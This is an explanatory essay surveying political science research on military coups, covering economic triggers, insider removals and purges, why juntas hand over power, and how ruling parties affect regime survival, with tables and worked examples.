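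*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (Galetovic and Sanhueza, 2000) treats long-term poverty and short-term recession separately in a model of coups against dictators. People in the model cannot see what policies the dictator has chosen, so they judge him by how the economy has done lately. He therefore fears a coup in a bad year, and that fear restrains him in ordinary years. In the model, higher income has no clear effect on the risk of a coup.

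Their data fit this. A recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47 percent on average, which would take a country's annual chance of an attempt from 4 percent to about 6 percent. The effect of income level was weak. Gassebner and colleagues later found that slow growth was one of the most reliable predictors, while income failed their test even though 33 of the 42 earlier studies had included it.

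Londregan and Poole could still be right about poverty. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a variable may matter even if it fails their test. Their models also hold a country's past coups constant, so if poverty brought on the first coup and that coup led to the others, much of poverty's effect would appear as an effect of the earlier coups. Poverty could also matter mainly because poor countries have more recessions or less capable governments.

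Countries' average growth in income per head differed sharply between years with coups and years without, according to a study of the 1960s to the early 1980s reported by The Globalist.

| | Years with a coup | Years with a lawful major change of government | Years with no major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries studied | −1.4% | +1.4% | +2.7% |
| Africa | −2.6% | −0.8% | +1.9% |
| Asia | +1.0% | +1.4% | +3.5% |

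For all countries, the gap between the first and last columns is 4.1 points. If a coup lowers growth by 2.3 points in the same year, as Tucker and Aya estimate, coups could have caused more than half of the gap.

Kim's *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (2016) uses the weather to get around this problem. Unusual rainfall or temperatures can slow an economy, but a coup cannot cause them, so plotters did not cause the resulting slowdown. Kim found that these short-run slowdowns significantly raised the probability of a coup attempt on all four measures of growth he used. Estimates that did not use the weather were close to zero. He attributes earlier weak results partly to errors in GDP figures and partly to studies that mixed brief shocks with permanent ones. His method assumes that bad weather affects coups only through growth, and it is most informative about farming economies, where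 weather matters most.

LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by master's students covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, found that growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors on their own. The students suggest that a slump is dangerous mainly when it leaves a government unable to pay its army. But a coup in the past five years added about ten percentage points to a country's predicted risk. The best predictor was military influence in government, which is high under a junta because officers run the government.

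Long-run growth does not always prevent coups either. The Globalist contrasted Ghana's stagnation with the success of Thailand, where incomes had grown by 4.9 percent a year since 1975. Nine months later, in September 2006, the Thai army overthrew the elected prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. It seized power again in 2014.

### Do crises threaten dictatorships at all?

*Democracy and Development*, a well-known study by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors, seems to contradict most of this. It compared how democracies and dictatorships cope with economic crises and concluded that crises do not destabilize dictatorships.

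They measured a dictatorship's survival by the length of the autocratic spell. Geddes and colleagues object that such a spell ends only when a country becomes democratic. If a recession leads one general to overthrow another and found a new regime, the spell continues and the dictatorship appears to have survived.

Suppose that 12 of 100 dictatorships in recession fall, three to democracy and nine to new dictators, while six of 100 with healthy economies fall, three to democracy and three to new dictators. The recession has doubled the number of breakdowns, but a researcher using spells of autocracy, which end only with democracy, would count three endings in each group and find no effect. Geddes and colleagues conclude that Przeworski and his co-authors showed only that crises do not make democratization more likely. Spells leave out most autocratic breakdowns, because most lead to another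 autocracy.

This objection shows that spells were the wrong measure, but not that crises bring dictatorships down. Galetovic and Sanhueza's result is better evidence that they do, since it counts coup attempts whether or not democracy followed. But about half of coup attempts fail, and in autocracies roughly half of the successful ones only replace the leader, so perhaps a quarter of attempts end a regime. If a military regime has a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, a recession would raise that to about 15 percent, and the regime's chance of falling to a coup from about 2.5 to 3.7 percent. That adds only about one percentage point to the 13 percent of military regimes that fail in an average year. The total effect would be larger if recessions also bring regimes down through protests or push juntas into handing over power.

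### Where coups happen, and who carries them out

Structural models can be good at identifying countries at risk of a coup. Lehoucq's model predicted 80 percent of the successful coups in his Latin American data. Half of the coups it missed were in the first decades of the twentieth century, and the rest arose from bitter conflicts between presidents and legislatures. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, an earlier IMF paper with the same main title as Tucker and Aya's, tested their model on coups they had not used to build it. It gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023, including those in the Sahel.

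A success rate like Lehoucq's is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a model that predicted a coup everywhere, every year, would never miss one. Even an accurate estimate of coup risk is little help in predicting when a coup will happen. A country with a 20 percent risk of a coup each year will probably avoid one in any given year, but it has an 89 percent chance of at least one within ten years.

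*Rethinking Coup Risk*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa, argues that the region's armies and economies are so similar that structural theories were little help in predicting which governments would fall. It instead explains coup risk by the allies that rulers choose. Many African governments tried to stay in power by keeping urban consumers happy, but the study concludes that this made coups more likely, and that leaders who allied with established rural elites were better at preventing them.

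Burkina Faso illustrates the problem. The LSE students' model gave the country a high risk for 2022, and nine of the ten past cases that most resembled it had gone on to have coups. Burkina Faso had two that year. The first, in January, brought Damiba to power, and the second, in September, replaced him with Traoré, who was still in power more than four years later. Both men ruled the same poor country with the same history of coups, plus one additional recent coup in Traoré's case.

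## The view that allies and fellow officers bring them down

Damiba lost power to an officer who had served under him, and most dictators who fall by force fall to someone on their own side. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik listed the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign governments removed 16. Insiders were still the main threat when he excluded dictators who had held office for less than a year.

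### Who counts as an insider

Svolik counts a dictator as removed by insiders if the people responsible came from his inner circle, the government or the security forces, whether or not soldiers took part. This puts two different kinds of removal in one category. Nikita Khrushchev was replaced by Leonid Brezhnev in 1964 in a manoeuvre within the Soviet Communist Party, led by colleagues who shared power with him. The army officers who overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 were outside his ruling circle.

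Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, separate these dangers. They recorded how 773 leaders of non-democracies who took office between 1950 and 2016 came to power and how they left. They count 270 who lost power against their will. The leader's own colleagues removed 102 (38 percent), in a reshuffling coup or through a legal procedure such as impeachment. Another 66 (24 percent) fell in coups that replaced the whole regime. Rebels, protesters, assassins and foreign governments removed the remaining 102. Colleagues and coup-makers together account for 62 percent of forced exits, close to Svolik's figure, but the leader's actual partners in power account for only 38 percent.

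All these figures count only leaders who were forced out. About half of Sudduth and Bell's leaders resigned voluntarily, so insiders removed only about a quarter of all who left office. According to Frantz and Stein, cited by Zhu, coups account for roughly a third of all leader exits in autocracies. Insiders are therefore the main cause of forced exits, but most dictators leave in some other way.

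### The bargain between a ruler and his allies

No dictator can run the army, the police and the ministries alone, so he governs with a ruling coalition, the people whose joint support keeps him in power. After a coup, many of them are officers who took part in it. He gives them posts, money and influence over policy, and they protect him. Svolik's theory explains why this bargain so often breaks down.

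The ruler gains by taking more than his agreed share of power, for example by promoting his own men or moving a rival away from the troops in the capital. No court in a dictatorship can enforce a deal between the ruler and his generals, so their only effective deterrent is the threat to remove him. Since they may be killed if a coup fails, few will attempt one over the loss of a single command. The ruler can therefore take power in small steps, and each step that goes unpunished leaves his allies less able to resist the next.

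Secrecy makes allies more likely to rebel. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a ruler who alone knows how much the government has to share out. In a bad year he tells his allies that there is nothing for them, which may be true. They can't distinguish an honest ruler in a bad year from a dishonest one in a good year, and if they always accepted the excuse, he could use it every year. So they have to consider rebelling whenever he pays less than he promised. Even an honest ruler can then lose power because export prices fell, which is one way a recession could lead to a coup. Boix and Svolik argue that a council with regular meetings and known rules reduces this danger, because its members can check the ruler's claims.

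### When allies rebel

Boix and Svolik's model also specifies exactly when an ally will join a rebellion. Suppose a ruler needs the support of people who together hold 60 percent of the country's power. He holds 20 percent himself, so he recruits allies who hold another 40. The people he has left out hold the remaining 40 percent. A rival who won over all of them would still be 20 points short, so he would need half of the ruler's allies to defect.

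Each ally gets a reward worth 10 from the ruler and faces a punishment worth 20 if he joins a rebellion that fails. He privately hears a slightly inaccurate version of the rival's offer and doesn't know what the other allies have heard. An ally who is exactly undecided cannot tell whether he has heard a higher or lower offer than the rest, so in the model he thinks any share of the allies, from none to all, is equally likely to join. The rebellion needs half of them, so he gives it a 50 percent chance of succeeding.

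If he stays loyal, he keeps his 10 only if the rebellion fails, which is worth 5 on average. If he joins, he gets what the rival promised, minus a 50 percent chance of a punishment worth 20. (Boix and Svolik assume that even a defeated rival may look after his followers, for instance in exile.) An offer of 15 is also worth 5 on average, so he rebels if he thinks the offer is above 15. In general, an ally rebels when

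offer > share of allies who must defect × (current reward + punishment for failure)

The table shows how the condition changes as the ruler takes more power for himself, with the punishment fixed at 20.

| Ruler's own share of power | Share of allies who must defect | Offer needed if he pays allies 10 | Offer needed if he pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 15 | 10 |
| 30% | 67% | 20 | 13 |
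| 35% | 80% | 24 | 16 |

A ruler with 35 percent of the power who pays his allies nothing is slightly safer than one with 20 percent who pays them in full. Once a ruler holds more than 40 percent, everyone else combined has less than the 60 percent needed to govern, so no rebellion can succeed.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and established once they cannot. His example of the change is Stalin. Until the purges of 1936 to 1938, the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, made the main decisions together. Afterwards its formal rules stayed much the same, but Stalin decided who attended and when they met, often late at night and without minutes. But his associates regained some independence during the Second World War, and he attacked them one by one as soon as it ended.

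Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, uses this to explain why dictators' time in office varies so much. It fits the record of coup leaders, many of whom fall within a few years while a small number, such as Gaddafi, last for decades. The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe a ruler's share of power directly. It is therefore tempting to infer that a ruler was established from the fact that his allies never removed him, which makes the theory hard to refute.

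### How coup-makers turn on one another

Men who carry out a coup together have unusually good reasons to distrust each other. Each has just proved he is willing to overthrow a leader. Many command troops, and after the coup they usually take important posts, where they can appoint their own supporters. They also have the strongest claim to a share of the rewards.

The strongest of the plotters may still be eliminated. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Acemoglu and co-authors in which any group can eliminate the others if its combined strength is greater. If four men have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker men can eliminate the strongest because they have 12 between them. The remaining three are then safe. None of them can beat the other two together, and no two will remove the third because the stronger of the pair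 could then eliminate the weaker.

The strongest man cannot find partners to save him, because he is stronger than any two of the others combined and they know he would turn on them next. The three weaker men therefore unite against him. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the Soviet leadership's elimination of Lavrentii Beria after Stalin died. By the same logic, a junta of three roughly equal officers can last, but a junta of two cannot.

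This happened in Iraq after the coup of July 1968. Brigadier Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president and prime minister, General Salih Ammash interior minister, and General Hardan al-Tikriti defence minister. Al-Tikriti soon fell out with Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, who convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting a coup. Al-Bakr stripped al-Tikriti of his posts and exiled him, and assassins killed him in Kuwait in 1971. Al-Bakr then got rid of Ammash by sending him abroad as an ambassador. Nine years after al-Tikriti lost his posts, Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, forced al-Bakr to hand over all his offices to him.

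Goldring and Matthews tested whether this pattern is general. They traced 289 members of 32 ruling bodies formed after regime-change coups between 1948 and 2000, and recorded which members each body's first leader purged, meaning expelled from the ruling body and stripped of all other political offices. These leaders purged 31 of the 289 members.

| Members of the ruling body | Number | Purged | Share |
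|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and security chiefs who were key plotters | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Other officers and security chiefs | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilians who were key plotters | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Other civilians | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Goldring and Matthews explain the table by what a ruler gains and loses from a purge. He needs his officers against popular unrest and foreign enemies, so he mostly leaves them alone and purges civilians, who are easier to do without. But he does purge the officers who led the coup with him, because he sees them as the most likely to lead another.

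They expected civilian plotters to be the most vulnerable, because a ruler would gain from removing them and lose little. Only one of the nine civilian plotters was purged, but five were leaders of the Czechoslovak Communist Party, who governed through the party after taking power in 1948. Leaving a civilian plotter in place can be a mistake. In Afghanistan, Nur Muhammad Taraki kept Hafizullah Amin, who had helped plot the 1978 coup, and Amin later had him killed.

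The gap between the two groups of officers is based on only 18 purges. It remained when Goldring and Matthews controlled for how long each man had served and for differences between leaders and years, although the key term in their main model was only weakly significant. They chose the 32 bodies to get a varied group with good records, rather than at random. Twelve of the bodies lasted less than a year under their first leader, which left little time for a purge.

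Their study looks only at what leaders did to colleagues, but colleagues also removed leaders. At least eight of the 31 founding leaders in the sample lost power to another member of the same ruling group: in Egypt in 1954, Peru in 1963, Ghana in 1969 and again in 1978, Iraq in 1979, Nigeria in 1985, Lesotho in 1991 and Sierra Leone in 1996. That is about a quarter of the leaders, whereas leaders purged about a tenth of their colleagues.

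Chile shows how a leader can prevail over his fellow officers. In the junta of 1973, each service chief had one vote and decisions had to be unanimous. Pinochet, the army chief, chaired it first. He got the others to abandon the planned rotation of the chair and replaced unanimity with majority rule. The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, objected, and rumours spread that air force officers wanted to make him president. Pinochet demanded his resignation and, when Leigh refused, had him expelled from both the junta and the air force. This followed the sequence in Svolik's theory, except that Pinochet did most of it openly, where the other chiefs could see it.

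### Why the danger is low just after a coup

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) compared all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. For about their first three years, leaders who came to power by coup were less likely than other dictators to lose power in a coup. They were also more likely to purge their officers for about their first six years. If coup-makers were so dangerous to each other, a new ruler should instead be in most danger straight after the coup.

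In Svolik's theory, a ruler can weaken his allies largely because they cannot see exactly what he is doing. Sudduth starts by objecting that purges are usually public, often on purpose. Saddam Hussein announced the names of officers he suspected, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting. Something other than secrecy must therefore stop the remaining officers from striking back.

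Her answer is that officers will put up with a purge if they are weak now and expect to be stronger later. Let p1 be their chance of carrying out a successful coup today, and p2 the chance they expect to have later if the ruler leaves them alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p2/(1 + c). The officers tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than acting now, that is, as long as

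p2/(1 + c) ≥ p1

Suppose the allies' chance of a successful coup is 20 percent today and would recover to 40 percent without a purge. A purge that halves the later chance brings it down to 20 percent, so they gain nothing by acting at once and accept the purge. A harsher purge would provoke a coup. If their chance today is already 40 percent, even a small purge would make their later chance lower than today's, so the ruler does better to leave them alone.

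A successful coup weakens the officers for a while because it shows that enough armed men support the new ruler to overthrow a government. Anyone considering joining a new plot has good reason to expect that others will stay out. As loyalties change, this information goes out of date and the officers' chances of overthrowing him recover. The ruler knows this and purges them while they are still weak.

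Rulers who have tried the same thing at the wrong moment have often lost power. In Uganda, Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, while Amin still had the support of most of the army, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. By contrast, Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in 1969, survived after dismissing three of the officers who had helped put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but most of the army stayed out or fought for Nimeiry, who had the plotters executed.

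Sudduth did not count the punishment of officers who had fought against the coup, so the early purges were more than retaliation against them. Her results also held when she excluded purges of people tied to the previous government. Cause and effect are harder to separate. She argues that low coup risk allows a ruler to purge, but his purges may be part of the reason the risk is low, since both happen in the same few years. She also found that rulers purged more when their predicted coup risk was below their country's usual level. The model behind that prediction included whether the ruler had taken power by coup, so this finding is not entirely separate evidence.

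### Replacing a regime or only its leader

Sudduth's first study grouped all coups together, but she and Bell later asked whether the type of coup matters. They start from the premise that every dictator claims to be strong, and that parades and rigged elections prove little because weak rulers stage them too. Overthrowing an entire regime is better evidence of strength because a weak leader would find it much harder to do. A general who pushes aside another general from the same junta has shown only that the junta is divided, and a leader who inherits power has shown even less. Isabel Perón, who was Juan Perón's wife, vice-president and chosen successor in Argentina, fell less than two years after taking over.

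Sudduth and Bell estimate that leaders who replaced a whole regime, through a coup, rebellion or uprising, were three to five times less likely to be forced from power than leaders who came to power when the existing regime was reorganised. The second group includes leaders of reshuffling coups, but also 88 people whom a regime chose during an emergency, such as a popular uprising. These emergency appointees were especially likely to be overthrown from outside the regime, so the gap between leaders of regime-changing coups and leaders of reshuffling coups may be smaller.

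The protection covers only attempts by outsiders to overthrow the regime, and it disappears after six to nine years, depending on the comparison. It did not deter assassins, foreign governments or the leader's own colleagues. Sudduth and Bell estimate that, compared with leaders who did not come to power by coup, those who entered by a regime-change coup had about a sixth of the odds of falling in another one. Their odds of falling in a reshuffling coup were no lower.

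Leaders who had entered by a reshuffling coup had roughly twice the odds of losing power in another. Sudduth and Bell conclude that the coup trap is mainly one reshuffle leading to the next. This would explain how coups can recur despite the lull that follows a coup. During the lull, a new regime is safer from outsiders, but its own members can still quarrel and replace its leader repeatedly.

### Why coup leaders' time in office is still short

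Coup leaders nevertheless stay in office for only about 5.4 years on average, and the protection Sudduth and Bell found is too narrow to lengthen their stay much. It covers outside challengers, who act through regime-change coups, rebellions and protests, and these caused 125 of the 270 forced exits they recorded. Zhu's data imply that coup leaders face about a 9 percent chance of being forced out each year. If their forced exits divide like other dictators', outside challengers account for about 4 of those 9 points. Even complete and permanent protection from these challengers would lower coup leaders' total exit rate only from about 18 to 14 percent a year, and raise their average stay from about five and a half years to seven. The real protection is partial and temporary, so its effect must be smaller.

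Holding the method of entry and other factors constant, Sudduth and Bell estimate that military dictators have about twice civilian dictators' odds of losing power to their own colleagues in a given year. Military dictators were also about twice as likely to resign voluntarily. Since most coup leaders are officers, they tend to be safer from outsiders but in more danger from the men around them.

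The timing fits as well. About 60 percent of leaders who took power by coup, civil war or protest were still in office three years later, a loss of about 16 percent a year. That is close to the 18 percent implied by an average stay of 5.4 years. The 60 percent is probably a little high for coup leaders alone, because it includes rebels and because Sudduth and Bell left out 93 leaders they judged to be placeholders. One was General Kébreau of Haiti, who governed for four months in 1957. Goldring and Matthews include his military council among the 32 bodies in their sample.

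Zhu's survival curves for coup leaders fall steeply from the start, while Sudduth found a lull. Sudduth counted only removals by coup, whereas Zhu also counted assassinations and resignations under pressure, which may explain part of the difference. The average of 5.4 years covers coup leaders in general. In Sudduth and Bell's data, 95 leaders entered by reshuffling coups and 108 by regime-change coups. If leaders installed by reshuffles are brought down more often, the average for founders of new regimes alone would probably be higher. Neither study reports that figure.

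A bigger problem for the idea that quarrels among allies explain the fall of whole regimes is that a regime survives when its junta replaces the chairman. If military rulers usually lost power this way, they would fall much more often than their regimes do. Judging by Geddes and colleagues' rates, the regime also ends in two thirds to four fifths of cases where a military regime's leader loses power, so at most a third are simple reshuffles. Some military regimes fall to coups by a rival faction of the army. But many end because the officers hand over power, and a quarrel they cannot settle may be one of their reasons.

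## The view that juntas leave to protect the army and because they lack a party

Military regimes survive for less time than democracies or other kinds of autocracy (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014, *Military Rule*). It is odd that juntas give up power so often, because even a junta that cannot settle a quarrel still commands the country's soldiers, who have weapons, training and a chain of command that punishes disobedience at every rank. One explanation is that most officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. Another is that officers lack the organized civilian support that a ruling party provides.

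### What officers want

Geddes (1999) argued in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* that most officers lack the desire to stay in office that most theories of politics assume. Officers differ in class, ethnicity and ideology, but research on many armies suggests that most professional soldiers value the army's survival and effectiveness above anything else. They want discipline, good budgets and control over their own promotions. The worst outcome for them is one part of the army fighting another, because trust can take decades to recover. Geddes allows for exceptions, such as Nigeria and Thailand, where officers have also joined up to get rich.

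She models the choice between governing and staying in the barracks as a game between two factions. The majority prefers the barracks and the minority prefers to govern, but both care most about acting together. Her payoffs are illustrative.

| | Minority governs | Minority stays in the barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority governs** | Majority 4, minority 5 | Majority 0, minority −10 |
| **Majority stays in the barracks** | Majority 3, minority −20 | Majority 5, minority 4 |

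When both factions are in government, leaving alone lowers the majority's payoff from 4 to 3 and the minority's from 5 to −10. When both are in the barracks, taking power alone lowers the majority's payoff from 5 to 0 and the minority's from 4 to −20, since officers who attempt a coup without support risk prison or execution. Each faction prefers staying together, whether in government or in the barracks, to any split.

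With these payoffs, a little doubt about whether the other faction will stay can end a junta. If the majority thinks the minority will stay in government with probability p, staying is worth 4p to the majority and leaving is worth 3p + 5(1 − p), so the majority stays only if p is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. The minority enjoys governing more, so it stays as long as it puts the chance that the majority will stay above about 62 percent. The thresholds depend on the payoffs, but the officers who were lukewarm about governing will generally want to leave first, and the rest will then do better to leave too than to stay without them.

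Geddes argues that when an army takes power or gives it up, a faction that moves first and convincingly can bring the others along, even if they would have preferred something else. A military president is well placed to lead the army out of government. Hardliners can also move first by overthrowing him, and most officers will accept that too, so the same quarrel may end in elections or in another coup.

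A coup can also fail because officers expect their colleagues to oppose it. When plotters seized Spain's parliament in 1981, much of the army would probably have gone along with them. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders to say that he would resist. Some obeyed him out of loyalty, while others took his call as a sign that most of their colleagues would side with him.

### Why party officials and a strongman's followers stay

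Officials of a ruling party mostly want to hold office. In Geddes's game, a minority faction gets a payoff of 8 if everyone is in office and 3 if the leader's faction shuts it out while the party still rules. If the party loses power, the minority gets 5 for holding seats in opposition and 0 for holding none. Both factions are therefore better off in office, whatever the other does. During a leadership struggle, most officials stay quiet and wait to see who wins.

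Unlike officers in a junta, a strongman's followers have no military career to return to when the regime ends. Few of them could expect a job, or even their freedom, under the next government. The strongman decides how much to share with them, and they can either accept it or join a plot that will probably fail and may get them killed. They generally stay with him for as long as he can pay them and uncover plots, and they become dangerous when he falls ill or runs out of money.

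### Do juntas leave, or do others throw them out?

If Geddes is right, juntas should give up power during milder economic trouble than other dictatorships. In the year before military regimes fell, income per head was still growing by 0.4 percent on average. It had shrunk by 0.5 percent before personalist regimes fell and by about 4 percent before single-party regimes did. In *Authoritarian Breakdown*, Geddes (2004) later tested whether slow growth does more damage to military regimes. She estimated that it does, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Military regimes were still more than three times as likely to break down as personalist ones when she held income, growth and region constant, so the economy explains only part of their weakness.

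If this view is right, juntas should also leave voluntarily more often than other dictatorships. *Military Rule* reports that coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions ended about 43 percent of the military regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010, compared with 64 percent of dominant-party regimes and more than 90 percent of personalist ones. Nearly all the military regimes that ended without force gave way to democracy. Members of military regimes ran in 19 percent of the elections that ended their rule, while incumbents from the other two types ran in about 80 percent.

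We can separate the two kinds of ending by combining these shares with Geddes's earlier figures. In an average five-year period, 35 percent of military regimes and 20 percent of personalist regimes fell.

| Endings per 100 regimes over five years | Military | Personalist |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | 15 | 18 |
| Not forced | 20 | 2 |

By this estimate, juntas are no easier to overthrow than strongmen, and the whole difference in how long the two last comes from juntas that leave without force. The estimate is rough because it combines two datasets with different dates. It also counts a junta as leaving without force if it calls elections under heavy pressure.

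A more serious objection is that coup leaders who become strongmen drop out of the military category, so the remaining juntas look more willing to give up power than coup-makers in general are. The rulers of Egypt, Chad, Guinea and Gabon, for example, stayed in power by winning elections. Geddes could reply that they are strongmen, whom her argument was never meant to cover, but then it would explain little about many of the coup-installed regimes in power today.

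### Brazil's long withdrawal

Brazil's military regime of 1964 to 1985 is a good test of this view because officers governed as a group. Before the coup, the plotters consulted widely to build a consensus. They made General Humberto Castello Branco president partly because he followed rules and seemed to lack personal ambition, and he did not try to keep power. Senior officers, with a few civilians, then chose each successive president and enforced limits on his term.

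General Ernesto Geisel, who became president of Brazil in 1974, began a gradual return to civilian politics. In 1977 he dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, a hardliner who wanted to succeed him. An amnesty in 1979 protected the regime's own agents as well as its opponents, and in January 1985 an electoral college chose an opposition civilian, Tancredo Neves, as the next president. Neves fell ill before taking office, and his running mate, José Sarney, took over in March.

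Much of Brazil's transition fits Geddes's argument. A military president moved first, most officers followed him, and the army returned to the barracks intact and on favorable terms. Her game also suggests that a serious split should bring a quick exit, but the army stayed in power for more than seven years after Geisel won his quarrel with the hardliners. Brazil's officers seem to have left slowly because they were strong enough to choose their terms. They had also founded a party, ARENA, in the mid-1960s, so Brazil is not a clear example of a junta without one.

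Argentina's regime of 1976 to 1983 was more divided. Its factions spent months before the coup negotiating how to share power, and the resulting institutions were so cumbersome that they sometimes nearly paralysed the government. The first military president then tried to break an agreement to rotate the presidency. But the regime gave way to elections only after it lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, so it is hard to say how much the quarrels contributed to its end.

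### What happens to rulers after they leave

How attractive it is for officers to return to the barracks depends on how they are treated afterwards. Most can resume their careers, and nervous new governments have often raised military pay and budgets. Geddes found in 1999 that most democratic governments had prosecuted nobody for crimes committed under a dictatorship, with or without an amnesty, and that none had prosecuted more than a few people. Amnesties that seemed vital during negotiations may therefore have made little difference to whether officers were prosecuted.

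Bargaining power did not always protect officers from prosecution either. South Korea's officers seemed to have negotiated well, but a court convicted two former military presidents in 1996 (they received pardons the next year). Officers now have more to fear than Geddes's count suggests, because Argentina reopened its cases in the 2000s and its courts have since convicted more than a thousand people.

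A regime's leader runs a greater risk than his colleagues, but researchers have disagreed about which dictators fare worst. One study found that military dictators were more likely than other dictators to face death, prison or exile, while two found that this was true of personalist dictators. *Military Rule* attributes the disagreement to whether each study counted military strongmen, who led a little over half of the personalist regimes, as military dictators. Military strongmen probably face worse fates than the leaders of juntas.

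Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that dictators are more likely to be punished if a new autocracy replaces their regime than if a democracy does. A junta leader who expects a counter-coup may therefore be safer handing over to elected civilians first. His fellow officers can push him to do so while they still have some control over him, but a strongman can refuse.

Good prospects probably make withdrawal easier, but the evidence can't show by how much. Rulers responsible for the most killing have the most reason to stay in power until they are overthrown, so some of the gap in punishment may reflect what rulers had done rather than how they left.

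### The missing party

The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued in the 1970s that military rulers could administer a country but would struggle to build the civilian support they needed to survive. Officers have been better at building that support than he expected. According to *Military Rule*, about 60 percent of dictators who seized power by force later created a party or allied with an existing one. Regimes whose military founders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one.

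*Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018), gives somewhat lower figures. Among groups that had no party when they seized power, 38 percent later created one and 9 percent took over an existing one. Regimes that created a party after seizing power by force lasted more than twice as long as similar regimes without one.

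The chapter explains why sharing power with other officers is often not enough. If the army is divided, the senior officers who bargain with the ruler cannot promise that a captain from another faction will obey them. That captain may launch his own coup, and the rest of the army may accept it to stay united.

Benin had this problem throughout the 1960s. Its army had only 1,700 men in 1965. Most officers were from the south and most enlisted men were from the north. Successive military rulers tried ethnically balanced cabinets and broad councils that included junior officers, but army factions still overthrew two governments, in 1967 and 1969. Major Mathieu Kérékou took power in 1972 and survived several coup attempts in his first two years. In 1974 he began to build a party from civilians who depended on him, which gave him enough support to move his most dangerous rivals out of key posts.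 He stayed in power until mass protests forced him to democratize in 1990.

A party can also discourage a coup by bringing out crowds of supporters, because officers do not want to order their men to fire on them. In Paraguay, two leading officers publicly criticized a treaty that General Alfredo Stroessner wanted to sign, which insiders took as a sign of a possible coup. His party assembled 50,000 people in the capital to support him, and the army dropped its objections.

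Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, gives a different explanation of why parties help regimes last. If a party controls access to high office, the dictator's allies can expect promotion later and have less reason to rebel now. Geddes and colleagues object that this seldom describes parties founded after a coup. The dictator or a close relative led three quarters of those parties, and in 45 percent of the regimes the dictator also chose the members of the party's executive committee. Such a party can't hold the dictator to his promises, and it makes him less dependent on the officers who could.

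### Do parties keep rulers in power, or do durable rulers build parties?

The finding that regimes with parties last three times as long as those without is weak evidence that parties help, because a ruler has to survive for a while before he can found one. Siad Barre of Somalia founded his party seven years after the 1969 coup. Suppose every junta faces a 13 percent risk of falling each year, whether or not it has a party, and every ruler who lasts five years founds one. Regimes with parties would then last nearly 13 years on average, and those without them less than three.

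Yearly risks are a better guide. Geddes and colleagues estimate that regimes without a party had a 10.1 percent chance of collapse each year, compared with 4.5 percent for those that founded one after seizing power, after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for the regime's age. The comparison is still biased in favour of parties if it counts the years before a party was founded as years with one, because a ruler had to survive those years to found it.

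It is less likely that the rulers who founded parties were simply the strongest ones. Two thirds of junior officers who took power founded a party, compared with just over a quarter of middle-ranking and senior officers. A junior officer can usually take power only where the army's hierarchy has broken down, so the founders often started from weaker positions. In Colombia in the 1950s, the army was united enough to stop General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla from founding a new party. He dropped the proposal after more than a hundred angry officers met him.

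The chapter also compares 67 rulers before and after they founded a party, and their risk of a coup was lower afterwards. This rules out fixed differences between rulers as the explanation, but not other changes they made at about the same time. The dictator personally controlled internal security in 72 percent of regimes that founded a party, compared with 27 percent of those that never had a party. Regimes that founded a party were also three times as likely to set up a paramilitary force to protect him. These forces may provide some of the protection that seems to come from the party.

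The new parties were associated with fewer reshuffling coups but not with fewer regime-change coups, so they do more to explain why a ruler keeps his job than why his regime lasts. Geddes and colleagues conclude that the regime's extra years must come from something other than preventing coups. A party may help a regime survive a change of leader. Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, found this for dictatorships with parties and legislatures. Parties probably lengthen military rule, but by less than the raw comparison suggests.

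### Regimes founded by revolution

Regimes founded by revolution last much longer than those founded by coup. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues studied all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and found that those born of violent social revolution were especially durable. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* puts their average time in power at nearly 40 years, compared with 15 for other autocracies.

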